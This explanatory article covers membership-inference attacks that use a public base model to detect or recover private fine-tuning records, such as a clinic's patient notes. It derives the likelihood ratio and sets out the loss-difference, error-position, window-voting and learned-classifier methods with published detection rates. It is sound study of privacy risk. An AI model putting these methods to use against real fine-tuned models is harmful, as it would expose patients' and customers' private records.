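# How public base models expose private fine-tuning data, and what defenders can guarantee

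## Base models, fine-tuning and what counts as extracting private data

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Most organisations build theirs by downloading a public model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and continuing its training on their own private records, such as patient notes, contracts or customer emails. The public model is the base model, and the adapted version is the target model. An outsider who can query the target can also download the base and compare the two, and the differences contain information about the private records.

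Hospitals have a legal reason to run models on their own machines. Most commercial models run on the vendor's servers, so using one means sending patient data outside the hospital, which may violate the hospital's security policy and laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy statute. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* (2026) describes the alternative of running an open-weight model locally. Fine-tuning then improves the results. Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, fine-tuned the open model Mixtral 8×7B at a Swiss hospital, using between 1,028 and 1,920 notes for each of three kinds of admission. Physicians gave its drafts a median score of 33 out of 45, compared with 28 for the same model with instructions alone and 32 with four sample notes in the prompt, so they rated fine-tuning only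 slightly above good prompting. The gain can be larger in diagnosis. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale, which raised the share of cases where its first-choice diagnosis was correct from 48.6% to 54.8%.

Suppose a smaller clinic downloads a public model, trains it for three passes over 2,000 patient notes, and lets staff and a few outside practices use the result to draft letters. Anyone who can use the drafting tool can also download the same public model.

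### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. After "patient reports chest", the clinic's model might give "pain" a probability of 0.8 and "tightness" 0.1.

The same machinery can score a text that already exists. One looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and multiplies them together. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead:

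log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term on the right is a log-probability, and the loss is the negative of their sum or average over the text. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, their product is 0.008, whose natural logarithm is −4.83, so the average loss is 1.21 per token. A low loss means the model gave the text a high probability.

Training directly minimizes the loss. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower it, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and repeats the same step on a much smaller corpus.

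Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains two narrow matrices for each chosen weight matrix. The model adds the product of these two matrices to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the narrow matrices) of 16, they have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. The Swiss team used QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights. With either method, the clinic's target model is the public base plus a change learned from the private notes.

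### Confirming, completing and recovering a record

"Extracting private data" covers at least three different harms, and evidence about one of them often does duty for another.

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether it is a member, meaning one of the private training records. The attack reveals no new text, but it can still reveal private information if the training records share a trait. For example, if the clinic trained only on notes from its addiction service, an employer with a copy of someone's note learns from a positive result that this person was a patient there.

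An attacker completing a record knows part of it and wants the rest. *Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital whose notes each begin with the patient's name, so the attacker has two to eight tokens to start from. The paper's easier test gives the attacker the first 50 tokens.

A correct completion does not by itself prove a leak. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inferring tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough, which is sound medicine, from inferring it from hypertension and knee pain only because that patient's training record contained it, which is a breach. The team tested a model of coded hospital records. Given demographic details such as age and sex, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance, and its predictions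 improved as the prompt included more of the patient's history. Some of these predictions were ordinary inference. For example, one prompt contained a very low count of an immune cell that HIV depletes, and the model predicted HIV. Another prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls, yet 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. The team flagged that case for further checks, but it may also be inference, since falls and drinking often go together.

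The base model serves as a control, because whatever it also produces cannot have come from the private notes. When Li and colleagues prompted with 500 tokens of a training record, 28.17% of the fine-tuned model's outputs contained a run of 30 tokens copied from the rest of the record. For the base model the figure was 7.24%, presumably from boilerplate and text that recurs within a note. With 50-token prompts, the figures were 2.29% for the fine-tuned model and zero for the base model. Across 10,000 outputs, Li and colleagues counted 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. They had deliberately left the records identifiable to measure the worst case. De-identification would remove much of this information but not all. Their detection tool missed 30 items in 200 outputs they reread by hand, and *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (2026) points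 to device identifiers and medication names as details that survive the usual cleaning.

Recovering an unknown record is the hardest attack because the attacker starts with no text about the patient. The attacker must generate many outputs and then decide which of them are real records. Making that decision is a form of membership inference.

Being able to confirm that a text was in the training data does not mean being able to recover it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,000 texts that their attack marked most confidently as pretraining data, and the attack was right about 713 of them. They then measured how easily the model would produce the second half of each text from the first. The easiest of the 713 would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

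### How to score an attack

A membership attack gives every text a score. One of the two main ways researchers summarise these scores is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUC describes average performance over all thresholds, it is the wrong measure for someone accusing a particular clinic of using a particular note.

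The other measure is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The attacker sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of non-members cross it, then counts the members that do. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting attacks this way, at very low false positive rates. In one of its examples, an attack that flags texts with low loss caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

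Even at a low false positive rate, most of the notes an attack flags may be non-members if members are rare. Suppose an attack on the clinic catches half the members at a 1% false positive rate. Run over 40,000 notes that include the clinic's 2,000, it flags 1,000 members and 380 non-members, so 72% of the flagged notes are members. Run over a million notes, it flags the same 1,000 members and 9,980 non-members, so only 9% are members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that a low false positive rate doesn't account for how rare members usually are. This objection is weaker when an attacker holds a single note and already has good reason to suspect it is one of the clinic's.

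### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed than pretraining data

For a while, membership inference seemed hardly to work on language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five attacks against Pythia, a family of open research models, using text from its pretraining corpus. AUC stayed below 0.6 in every domain except computer code. They attributed this to the size of the corpus, training on it only about once, and the unclear boundary between members and non-members. In the Wikipedia portion, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an average non-member also occurred in the training data.

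That finding no longer holds. In the same year, *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) showed that attacks on pretraining data succeed when the attacker pools evidence from many documents. Hayes and colleagues later trained more than 4,000 comparison models and beat chance on single texts, although AUC stayed under 0.7 in ordinary training conditions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled experiment so far. The team re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with thousands of chosen documents inserted, and used the institute's own run as a matching model without them. For documents inserted once, AUC reached 0.767, and the true positive rate was 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate. So one exposure in pretraining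 leaves a detectable trace, but for most documents it is of little use for showing that the particular document was in the training data, even with a matching model that no attacker would have.

Fine-tuning changes all the conditions that kept the trace faint. The clinic's 2,000 notes come to perhaps a million tokens, whereas OLMo 2 was trained on 4 trillion before its final stage. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's coded record and tested whether the trained model favoured the correct label. With 228,508 patients, the AUC was 0.549, and other tests found no reliable way to reconstruct individual patients. With 1,000 patients, the AUC was 1.000. The same kind of record can therefore be nearly hidden in one model and fully exposed in another, but the comparison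 exaggerates the effect of the number of patients because the team deliberately overtrained the 1,000-patient model. Neither model had a public base.

Repetition matters as much. Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of 0.620 with a single pass over a dataset and 0.744 with two passes over half of it, for the same total amount of training. Banaei and colleagues inserted some documents several times and, at a 1% false positive rate, detected 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. The last three figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs of documents. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact repeat. Clinicians often copy a previous note forward and edit it, so a patient with six follow-up visits may get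 far more than three exposures from the clinic's three passes.

Timing also affects how much of a document's effect lasts. In the OLMo experiment, documents from the first 4,000 training updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run, while those from after update 20,000 kept 82%. The late documents had a smaller peak effect because updates shrank over the run, and the two tendencies nearly cancelled out. The clinic's notes come last, so no later training weakens their effect.

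Stopping fine-tuning early only partly protects the training data. In the Yale experiments on a medical variant of Llama 3, verbatim copying had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh.

### The argument that leakage is near-unavoidable

From all this one can build a general argument about private fine-tuning of public models. It has four premises.

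1. Training raises the probability of its own examples.
2. A public base model shows the probabilities before that training.
3. A released base model cannot be recalled.
4. A useful target must reveal something of its own probabilities.

Training raises the probability of its examples on average, but it also raises the probability of similar text. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that were in neither run's training data gained 0.0421 per token in log-probability from the presence of other papers, more than the 0.0232 that inclusion itself added. A note from a nearby clinic, written in the same house style, may gain in the same way without having been in the training data.

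An attacker can use the public base model to discount text that was already likely before fine-tuning. This is usually done with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to a text divided by the probability the base model assigns to it. The comparison assumes that the attacker knows which base model the clinic used. A publisher can take down a base model's download page but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. This limit applies only to clinics whose base model is already public.

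The premise about useful targets is the most open to interpretation. A tool that returns only text still draws that text from the model's probabilities, so repeated answers can be used to estimate them. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only generated text and performed about as well as advanced attacks that read the probabilities directly. However, it was tested on pretraining data, where the attacks it matched are often weak. The word "reveal" also doesn't specify to whom. A tool that only the clinic's own doctors can reach reveals nothing directly to a stranger.

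The four premises are therefore not enough to establish the "near-unavoidable" conclusion, because they imply that some signal exists but not how large it is. The clinic may be able to shrink the signal, for instance with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. The open question is whether the clinic can shrink it enough that an attacker gains almost nothing, and still have a model that drafts better letters than the public one.

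## Why comparing a model with its base reveals what it was trained on

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack flags any text with a low loss. Much of the text it flags is easy to predict anyway. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) drew 200,000 samples from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and examined those the model rated most probable. They included the entire text of the MIT software licence, which occurs thousands of times in the training data, but also many texts that repeated a single phrase, which the model had not memorised.

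The clinic's notes would cause the same problem. "Discharged home in stable condition" has a low loss whether or not the clinic trained on a note containing it, while an odd sentence about a rare injury may keep a fairly high loss even after three training passes. This also explains why the low-loss attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* identified no members at a strict threshold. That experiment tested an image-recognition model on images of which half were members. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members, so a high loss was good evidence against membership. But only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members, slightly fewer than in a random draw, so a low loss was no evidence of membership.

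The remedy is to correct each score for how easy the example is. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and Cormode, 2021) found that this correction raised AUC by up to 0.10 on common benchmarks. The correction requires a reference model that has not trained on the example, and here the public base is that model.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

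Suppose an attacker holds a note x and must choose between two hypotheses. Either the clinic trained on its other notes, D, together with x, or it trained on D alone. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the notes, so each hypothesis gives a probability distribution over the models that could result. If f is the model the clinic actually has, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = p(f | D and x) / p(f | D alone)

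Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if a test flags x whenever Λ exceeds a threshold, no other test with the same or a lower false positive rate has a higher true positive rate. To build a test, the attacker decides which possible models to treat as evidence of membership. Each model chosen adds its probability under "D and x" to the true positive rate and its probability under "D alone" to the false positive rate. Choosing the models with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second, which is Λ, therefore gives the highest true positive rate for a given false positive rate.

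Nobody can compute Λ directly, because it is a ratio of probabilities over billions of weights. It becomes simple under an idealisation, which is that training selects models in the proportions that Bayes's rule prescribes. Adding x to the data then multiplies the probability of each model by the probability that this model gives to x, and rescales so that the total is still 1:

p(f | D and x) = p(f | D alone) × p_target(x) / p_without(x)

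Here p_target(x) is the probability the clinic's model gives the note, and p_without(x) is the average probability that models trained on D alone give it. Dividing both sides by p(f | D alone) leaves

Λ = p_target(x) / p_without(x)

This is a ratio of two text probabilities. The attacker can get the top one from the target. For the bottom one the attacker substitutes the base model's probability:

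log Λ ≈ log p_target(x) − log p_base(x)

Thresholding this difference is optimal only under strong assumptions. The two hypotheses must differ only in the one note. Members and non-members must come from the same population of texts, since otherwise the text itself carries evidence that the ratio leaves out. Training must follow Bayes's rule, which several passes of gradient descent do only roughly. The base must also give x the same probability as models trained on the clinic's other notes do, and this assumption fails most seriously.

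*First Principles* does not rely on the Bayesian idealisation, but its attack takes a lot of computation. It trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses that each group gives the record. The score compares how probable the target's loss is under each curve. Wang and colleagues considered training that many large language models infeasible, so they divided the target's loss by the base's loss instead.

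### A worked example

Suppose the clinic's model gives two 20-token sentences the same average log-probability, −1.0 per token. One is a stock line about returning for follow-up in two weeks, and the other describes a patient who broke a wrist on the ferry to Mull. Their losses are identical, so loss alone cannot distinguish them.

The base gives the stock line an average of −1.1 and the ferry sentence an average of −2.0. Over 20 tokens, the log ratios are:

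- stock line: 20 × (−1.0 + 1.1) = 2
- ferry sentence: 20 × (−1.0 + 2.0) = 20

Fine-tuning made the stock line about 7 times as probable and the ferry sentence about 485 million times as probable, so only the ferry sentence looks like training data. Dividing the fine-tuned model's loss by the base model's leads to the same conclusion. The quotient is 0.91 for the stock line and 0.50 for the ferry sentence, and a lower quotient suggests that the text was in the training data.

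The target was trained on 2,000 notes that were not in the base's training data. Even if one of them contained the ferry sentence, the other 1,999 may also have raised that sentence's probability, so the figure of 485 million is not the odds that the clinic trained on it.

### The ideal reference and the base

The ideal reference is the same model trained on everything except the record in question. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares a German speaker and an English speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker has less to memorise, because they could have guessed many of the words beforehand. The ideal reference would be like the German speaker, since it would know the clinic's style of note as well as the fine-tuned model does. The base is like the English speaker, so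 comparing the fine-tuned model with it can make familiarity with the clinic's style look like memorisation of the record.

Banaei and colleagues measured how much a worse reference weakens the comparison. Their OLMo experiment used pairs of similar documents, with one of each pair inserted into training and the other held out. They calculated how many pairs an investigator would need to show that training had included a collection, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The investigator would need 13 pairs with the ideal reference, 14 with a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published checkpoint from which that stage of training began. That checkpoint corresponds to the clinic's public base. Random differences between training runs therefore added only one pair, and nearly all the increase came from using a reference that had missed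 the whole stage. An attacker could close much of the gap by training a model on the clinic's other notes, but those are private, and notes from elsewhere are only a substitute.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, call the base the most principled reference because it isolates what fine-tuning changed. In their measurements, however, most of that change did not depend on whether a text was in the training data. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for three passes over 10,000 synthetic educational texts, then compared its loss with the base's on those texts and on 10,000 held-out texts of the same kind. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by an average of 0.393 per token on the training texts and 0.331 on the held-out texts, or 84% as much.

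At those rates, an average 20-token non-member would have a log ratio of 6.6 and an average member 7.9. The stock line's ratio of 2 would be low even for a text outside the training data, so a ratio above zero is not a sign of membership. To set a sensible threshold, the attacker needs texts from the same field that were definitely not in the training data.

Chen and colleagues split the reduction in loss at token j into three parts:

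Δⱼ = 1[x in the training data] · δⱼ + ξⱼ + εⱼ

The bracket equals 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, so δⱼ, the effect of training on this particular text, appears only for members. The term ξⱼ is the effect of learning the field's vocabulary, which is zero for most tokens and very large for about 2% of them, and εⱼ is ordinary small variation. Because ξⱼ and εⱼ follow the same distribution in both groups, subtracting the non-members' average from the members' cancels them and leaves the average membership effect, 0.393 − 0.331 = 0.062 per token.

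A single word can hide an effect that small. Over 20 tokens, membership is expected to add about 1.2 to the log ratio. If fine-tuning raised the probability of one drug name from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, that name alone adds 4.6, whether or not the clinic trained on the sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a count of how often the target's loss is below the base's in short runs of tokens, ignoring the size of the difference.

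The shared gain can be smaller. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on news articles and found an average gain of 0.30 per token for members and only 0.02 for non-members, so the base was close to an ideal reference for that data. The two experiments differ in model, training and text, so the contrast has no single clear cause, but a base model already predicts news fairly well. Clinical notes, with their templates and abbreviations, may behave more like the educational texts.

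Even with the news articles, some non-members looked like members. The non-members that Ilić and colleagues' attack wrongly flagged were short, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for all non-members. They had gained 0.41 per token because the base model predicted them unusually badly. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes the same side effect more generally. Subtracting a reference score corrects the scores of easy non-members but raises those of some hard ones.

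In medicine, such an error can produce a false claim about a real person. *Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who know a few facts about a patient and use a likelihood ratio to infer others. If fine-tuning has taught the model that osteoarthritis and smoking often go together, an attacker may wrongly conclude that Jane Doe, who has osteoarthritis, smokes.

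### Why the signal sits on tokens the model still gets wrong

The membership effect is uneven across a text because a training step pushes harder on the correct token's score when the model gave that token a low probability. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct next token, the loss at that position is −log p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, so a training step pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p. The step also pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability.

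In the earlier example, the clinic's model continued "patient reports chest" with "pain" at a probability of 0.8 and "tightness" at 0.1. The upward push is 0.2 if the next word in a training note is "pain" and 0.9 if it is "tightness". The log-probability of "tightness" also has more room to rise, by up to 2.3 compared with 0.22 for "pain". If training on a note with "tightness" lifts that word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, its log-probability rises by 1.1, even though the model still incorrectly predicts "pain". A non-member note with "tightness" gets no direct push and benefits only from what the model learned from other notes.

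Ilić and colleagues tested this prediction by counting how often fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, where the fine-tuned model's top-ranked token was still wrong, the correct token moved up 69% of the time in members and 52% in non-members, a gap of 17 points. Where the top-ranked token was right, the gap was 4 points. Llama-2 on news and a smaller model on computer code showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 9 points where the top-ranked token was wrong and 1 to 2 points where it was right. The measure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a token that the base model already ranked first cannot move up, and such tokens are common where the fine-tuned model is right.

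Chen and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest drops in loss were mostly the field's common terms, which distinguish members from non-members poorly. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that fine-tuning had made less probable. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of terms the clinic uses often lowers the probability of others. Training directly on a text partly offsets that decline for the text's own tokens.

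### Whether a model can learn without leaving this trace

If models memorised individual records only because of a flaw in current training methods, better methods could remove the trace. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some kinds of data this is impossible without losing accuracy. The argument concerns classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as notes with diagnoses, and then labels new ones. Feldman measures memorisation of example i as

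mem(i) = Pr[correct on i after training with i] − Pr[correct on i after training without i]

This is the comparison with the ideal reference again, applied to a label instead of a text.

Real data contains many small groups. A few diagnoses account for most of the clinic's notes, and many rare ones account for the rest. In 2,000 notes, some kinds of case will appear exactly once. A few of these occur in about 1 patient in 2,000, so the clinic should expect to see more of them. Others occur in about 1 in a million. A single example isn't enough to tell the two apart. Memorising a 1-in-a-million case brings almost no benefit, but failing to memorise a 1-in-2,000 case means misdiagnosing the next such patient. A program with nearly the best possible accuracy must therefore memorise both.

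Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ depends only on the number of examples, n, and on how common each group is. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, with the second most common group half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a program that does not fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

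This result requires a good share of the data to come from groups with a frequency near 1/n, because otherwise τ₁ is negligible. Getting an example right must also make the program more likely to get the rest of its group right. Finally, the label of a one-off must be hard to predict from everything else the program has learned. This last condition may fail for a fine-tuned model. Its public base was probably trained on text about most rare diseases, so the clinic's single example may add little. The condition is more plausible for facts specific to the clinic, such as which consultant takes which referrals.

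Researchers still disagree about whether the argument applies to language models. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites that study's results as support, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

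Memorising a label also means storing much less than memorising a text. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this difference. It constructs prediction tasks, including predicting the next symbol in a sequence, in which every sufficiently accurate program must store nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. This holds for any training method. The result is closer to a hospital's concern, since a patient's address is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

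However, their proof relied on classes with only one example each. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied classes with more. They counted excess bits, meaning the information a model holds about its particular examples beyond what it needs for the general pattern. In one natural task, where each example is a list of d numbers, a model must hold at least on the order of d/n excess bits when a class has n examples. If d is 10,000, that is roughly 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 with ten, ignoring constants. In a task that Brown and colleagues had studied, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ. So memorization is necessary for isolated records and becomes less so for records with many near neighbours. Feldman and colleagues argue that this is relevant to language models because predicting the next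 token is a form of classification and models represent similar contexts as nearby points. This makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it for any actual language model.

Ghosh and colleagues tested language models directly by training 18 open models on artificial languages with known grammars, which let them separate learning the grammar from memorising particular strings. Under their stricter measure, a string counts as memorised only once its loss falls below the lowest loss a model reaches without training on it. When the models were best at predicting new strings, they had memorised nearly all the training strings from a highly varied language and a sizeable share from a more repetitive one. But any drop below that threshold counted, however small, so "unavoidable" here means only "more than zero" memorisation. Memorisation fell as the training set grew from 16 strings to 1,024. It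 also fell when the team temporarily dropped strings that the model had already learned, and this left predictions on new strings as good or better.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 method called Memorization Sinks, which gives each training text its own set of neurons to hold what the model memorises about it. Developers can then remove the memorised content more easily, without harming the model's general command of language. This is compatible with the necessity argument, because Feldman's theorem predicts the damage in rare cases, and general command of language is an average over mostly ordinary text. After such a removal, the clinic could not rely on a good average score and would have to check the unusual patients separately.

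A model can store information about a record in its weights without showing it in its output. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) keeps a fine-tuned model's adjustments for only a few influential tokens at each step, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, and takes the relative probabilities of all the others from the base. The paper reports no loss of usefulness, so most of the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base was unnecessary. But the few remaining adjustments are still differences from the base, and an attacker can look for them.

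## How accurately the comparison identifies training records

Since 2024, researchers have built increasingly accurate tests that look for such differences. Each test starts with a candidate text and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and its base assign to every token. The tests differ in how they combine these probabilities into one score.

### Comparing average losses

The simplest comparison is the loss ratio that Wang and colleagues used in 2024, which divides the target model's average loss on a text by the base model's. It requires running the text through each model once. Ilić and colleagues tested a close variant, the difference between the two losses, on nine combinations of model and text. Its mean AUC was 0.78, but at a 1% false positive rate it detected only 2.0% to 14.7% of training records, compared with 1% for random flagging.

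The comparison is weak partly because the base model has never learned the field's style. In 2024, Wenjie Fu and colleagues published self-prompt calibration, a method meant to build a better reference without seeing any private records. The attacker prompts the target to generate text and fine-tunes a copy of the base on the output. This copy learns the style but, ideally, little about any single note. The attacker then paraphrases the candidate several times and measures how stable its probability is under both models. This takes about 42 runs per text, plus the extra training.

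The evidence on whether this effort improves detection is mixed. In the same nine comparisons, self-prompt calibration detected more members than the simple loss difference in seven and slightly fewer in two. But when Chen and colleagues tested it on six synthetic datasets, its AUC was lower than the plain ratio's on five. The two teams ran different versions of the method, which may explain the disagreement.

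### Scoring the tokens the model still gets wrong

The error-position score, which Ilić and colleagues published in January 2026, uses the fact that training on a text moves probabilities most where the model still guesses wrong. The attacker finds every position where the target's top-ranked token differs from the actual one. At each of these positions, the attacker subtracts the base's log-probability for the actual token from the target's. If P is the sum of all the rises and N is the total size of all the falls, the score is

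EZ = P / N

If a sentence has five such positions, with changes of +1.1, +0.6, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.2, the increases add up to P = 2.1 and the decreases to N = 0.5, so the score is P/N = 4.2. Doubling every change would leave the score at 4.2, so a text full of rare words doesn't score higher just because its probabilities change more. The test needs two runs per text and no training.

In each main experiment, the team fine-tuned a model for up to three passes on 10,000 texts and compared them with 10,000 held-out texts from the same source. Every text was 128 tokens long. The table shows the share of training texts that each test detected at a 1% false positive rate. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and XSum and AG News are collections of news.

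| Test | GPT-2, WikiText | GPT-2, XSum | Llama-2 7B, AG News | Llama-2 7B, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's loss alone | 4.1% | 5.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Loss difference from base | 5.2% | 14.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Self-prompt calibration | 17.5% | 31.4% | 15.8% | 5.4% |
| Error-position score | 66.3% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 9.4% |

The Llama-2 results are for fine-tuning with LoRA. Updating all the weights instead raised detection on XSum from 17.6% to 99.0%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the error-position score still detected 33.1% of training records for GPT-2 on XSum and 14.6% for Llama-2 on AG News.

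Most of the improvement seems to come from which positions are scored, not from the formula. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 XL, the score had an AUC of 0.895 at positions the model got wrong and 0.797 at positions it got right. Counting the share of wrong positions where the probability had risen did slightly better than P / N, with an AUC of 0.904.

The paper's appendix extends the test to newer models, all fine-tuned with LoRA. On medical abstracts from PubMed, the score detected 46.4% of members for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only 6.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.6% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. On emails from the energy company Enron, it never detected more than 3.4%, although its AUC reached 0.886. Forwarded messages could explain this pattern, because a held-out email that repeats a training email would score like a member.

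### Counting votes from short runs of tokens

Chen and colleagues' window voting addresses the problem of a single drug name swamping a text's average. The attacker slides a window of w tokens along the text and counts a vote for membership whenever the base's total loss in the window exceeds the target's:

T(w) = votes for membership / number of windows

The final score averages T(w) over ten window lengths between 2 and 40. A 512-token text has 509 windows of four tokens. A drug name that fine-tuning made a hundred times as probable affects at most four of those 509 votes, and a larger increase in its probability would not affect any more of them.

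The expected membership effect grows in proportion to the window length w, while random variation grows only with the square root of w, so a vote based on one token is mostly noise. But longer windows overlap more, which leaves fewer independent votes, and they are more likely to contain a jargon term. On the two datasets for which the paper gives the optimum, the best single lengths were three and four tokens.

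Voting contributes most to the method's accuracy. On the educational texts, the full method had an AUC of 0.837. Adding up the sizes of the differences instead of counting votes lowered the AUC to 0.705, close to the plain ratio's 0.703.

Across eleven datasets, the paper reports a mean AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best earlier method, and a rise in detection at a 1% false positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%. The improvement is large, even though the figures are not entirely consistent. The results section gives the mean as 0.826, and the 0.754 matches the plain ratio's average on the six synthetic datasets alone.

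Larger models were more exposed. On the educational texts, window voting did no better than chance on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it had an AUC of 0.961 and detected 56.6% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate. Neither team tested the other's method, so these percentages don't show whether window voting or the error-position score is better.

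### Learning the pattern from other models

Researchers designed these scores by hand. The alternative is to train a classifier on examples of members and non-members, which used to require many shadow models for each target. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, avoided this by training one classifier on unrelated models. Anyone who fine-tunes a public model knows which texts they used, so labelled examples are plentiful.

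The team fine-tuned ten public models on each of three text collections. For every token of a candidate record, they recorded 154 numbers, including the losses of the public model and its fine-tuned version, the raw scores of each model's most and least likely tokens, and the rank each model gave to the other's most likely tokens. They then trained a small neural network, with fewer than 500,000 parameters, to predict from these numbers whether the candidate was in the fine-tuning data.

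They then applied it to models and datasets that they had not used to develop it. Across seven new transformers, the type of model behind most language models, it detected 37.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The error-position score detected 23.0% and the loss difference 5.6%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the rates were 17.1%, 6.1% and 1.4%, in the same order.

The classifier also worked on two models that process text without standard attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate tokens to one another, and on RecurrentGemma, which uses attention only over short distances. Its AUC was 0.963 on Mamba, 0.972 on RWKV and 0.936 on RecurrentGemma, compared with an average of 0.908 on the new transformers. These higher scores probably reflect greater exposure in these particular fine-tuned models rather than the classifier being better suited to unfamiliar designs, because the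 target's loss alone also worked better on them, with an AUC of 0.867 on Mamba against 0.622 on the transformers. The team had updated all the weights of these three models, while three of the seven transformers used LoRA, but restricting the comparison to fully fine-tuned transformers of similar size narrowed the gap only slightly.

To find out which inputs the classifier relied on, the team shuffled one group of them at a time. On transformers, shuffling the features that compare the target with its base lowered AUC by 0.390. Shuffling those from the target alone lowered it by 0.259, and those from the base alone by 0.185. The order was the same for the other three designs. The comparison group had 64 features and the other groups had 45 each, but on RWKV, shuffling the comparison group lowered AUC by more than three times as much as shuffling the target-only group. This is good evidence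 that the change from the base contains most of the signal, because here no one had designed the classifier to focus on that change.

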